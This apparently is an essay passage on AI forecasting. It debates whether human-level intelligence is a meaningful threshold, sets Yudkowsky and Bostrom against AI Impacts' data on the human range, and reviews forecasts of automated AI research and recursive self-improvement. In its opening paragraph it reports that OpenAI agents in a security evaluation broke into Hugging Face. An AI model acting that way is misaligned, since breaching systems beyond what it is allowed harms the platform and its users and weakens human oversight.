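GPT-4 could rarely complete software tasks that take a person an hour or more, but the models of late 2026 often can. They can keep track of a goal, detect when a step has failed and try something else. According to a METR investigation, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

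GPT-4's harmlessness is therefore poor evidence about its successors, which may be able to do harm that GPT-4 could not. The newer models haven't caused human extinction either, which is more relevant, but they have been around for months rather than years, and their developers restrict what they can do. Their record gives some reason to doubt that models this capable would quickly cause disaster, but much less reason to doubt that more capable ones would.

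The way planning improved supports part of Ward A's case. Planning grew over several years, with a lot of deliberate help, and its growth did not track prediction loss. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 could handle far longer tasks. If prediction loss is the objective scale, this contradicts the threshold view, on which planning should appear as a system passes a particular point on the scale. Somebody who worried about AI only because of an objective threshold should therefore worry less about the threshold, but should worry about planning itself, which models now have much more of.

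### How wide is the human range?

A forecaster who accepted Ward A's claim would have to say that AI passed human intelligence in 2023 and that this had little immediate effect on what people do. "Human level" would then be useless to forecast. Surveys have usually used a more practical definition. In his talk, Bostrom reported that leading AI experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, with "human-level" defined as doing almost any job at least as well as an adult.

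Bostrom and Yudkowsky had another reason to doubt that human level was a natural landmark. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. On the scale he prefers, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the low end, and the scale continues far beyond them. The last two are almost touching, since their brains have the same parts and a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of them was smarter.

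Bostrom uses the same picture and adds an argument from evolution. Only 250,000 generations separate Kanzi, a bonobo who learned 200 word symbols, and the physicist Ed Witten from their last common ancestor. Bostrom thinks this was too little time for complicated new machinery to evolve, so fairly minor changes must have made the difference. AI might then take many years to reach a mouse's level, many more to reach a chimpanzee's, and hardly any time to go from the village idiot's to Witten's. He says it would not stop at human level.

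Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far off to the right. The research group AI Impacts later collected evidence that favours Hofstadter. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* looks at how long machines took to cross the human range in particular skills:

| Skill | Distance crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | From a rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800 | About 40 years |
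| Go | Most of the range from beginner to top professional | About 25 years |
| Checkers | From a respectable amateur to world class | About 40 years |
| Jeopardy! (television quiz) | From the weaker champions to better than the best | 2 to 3 years |

People also differ greatly in what they achieve. In one year of the Putnam, an American mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Such differences are possible even though human brains are similar, just as one runner can be twice as fast as another with a similar body.

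AI Impacts cautions that most of its examples are board games, which may be unusual. It also argues that the variation among people gives little information about how fast AI will improve. Harmful mutations keep arising, so people would vary in ability however hard it was to improve on the human brain, just as breaking a random part makes a machine worse even if the machine is hard to improve.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Yudkowsky measures differences in brain design, while AI Impacts measures performance and years of engineering. Two minds could have almost the same design, yet building a machine that matches one could take decades longer than building a machine that matches the other. There is no agreed objective scale of intelligence, so the width of the human range depends on the measure used.

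The years since GPT-4 don't fully match either picture, and there was no single date on which AI passed through the human range. In mathematics, AI went from guessing at a school contest to settling open research problems in about three and a half years. That is far faster than in chess, though slower than Bostrom's "few moments", and companies spent enormous sums on it. In freelance work, the best AI agents still do worse than the professional on most projects, so they are still within the human range.

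### Why forecasters watch AI research

Human level could be an arbitrary point on any scale of intelligence and still matter for work that only humans have been able to do. Of this work, forecasters care most about AI research, because a machine that can do it can help build its own successor.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore uses milestones based on whether AI could replace people. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes an Automated Coder as an AI that the leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose between them for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher bar with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would reach when it preferred relying on AI researchers alone to relying on a team of the world's best human researchers without any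 AI.

These definitions avoid some of the problems with "human-level intelligence". They don't require a list of abilities or any weights, since a company that has to choose will weigh the abilities itself. GPT-4 clearly met neither definition, however well it predicted text. The definitions are also directly relevant to what forecasters want to know. Once AI does the research, the number and speed of human researchers no longer limit progress, and each improvement can speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. A time horizon or a prediction loss has no built-in link to such consequences. Lifland and colleagues point out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

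The forecasts have moved quickly. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the latest update thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

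Their main evidence was a METR investigation inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but was not confident about this. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

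In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against plans that work only if it comes that soon or only if it comes later. He and the AI Futures Project disagree by a year or two about the timing, but both think such a system would be very dangerous. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow down because they don't expect anyone to know how to align it (make its goals safe) in time.

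This is a threshold view too, but its threshold is the ability to take over AI research. No system has passed that threshold yet, so our survival so far isn't evidence against this view.
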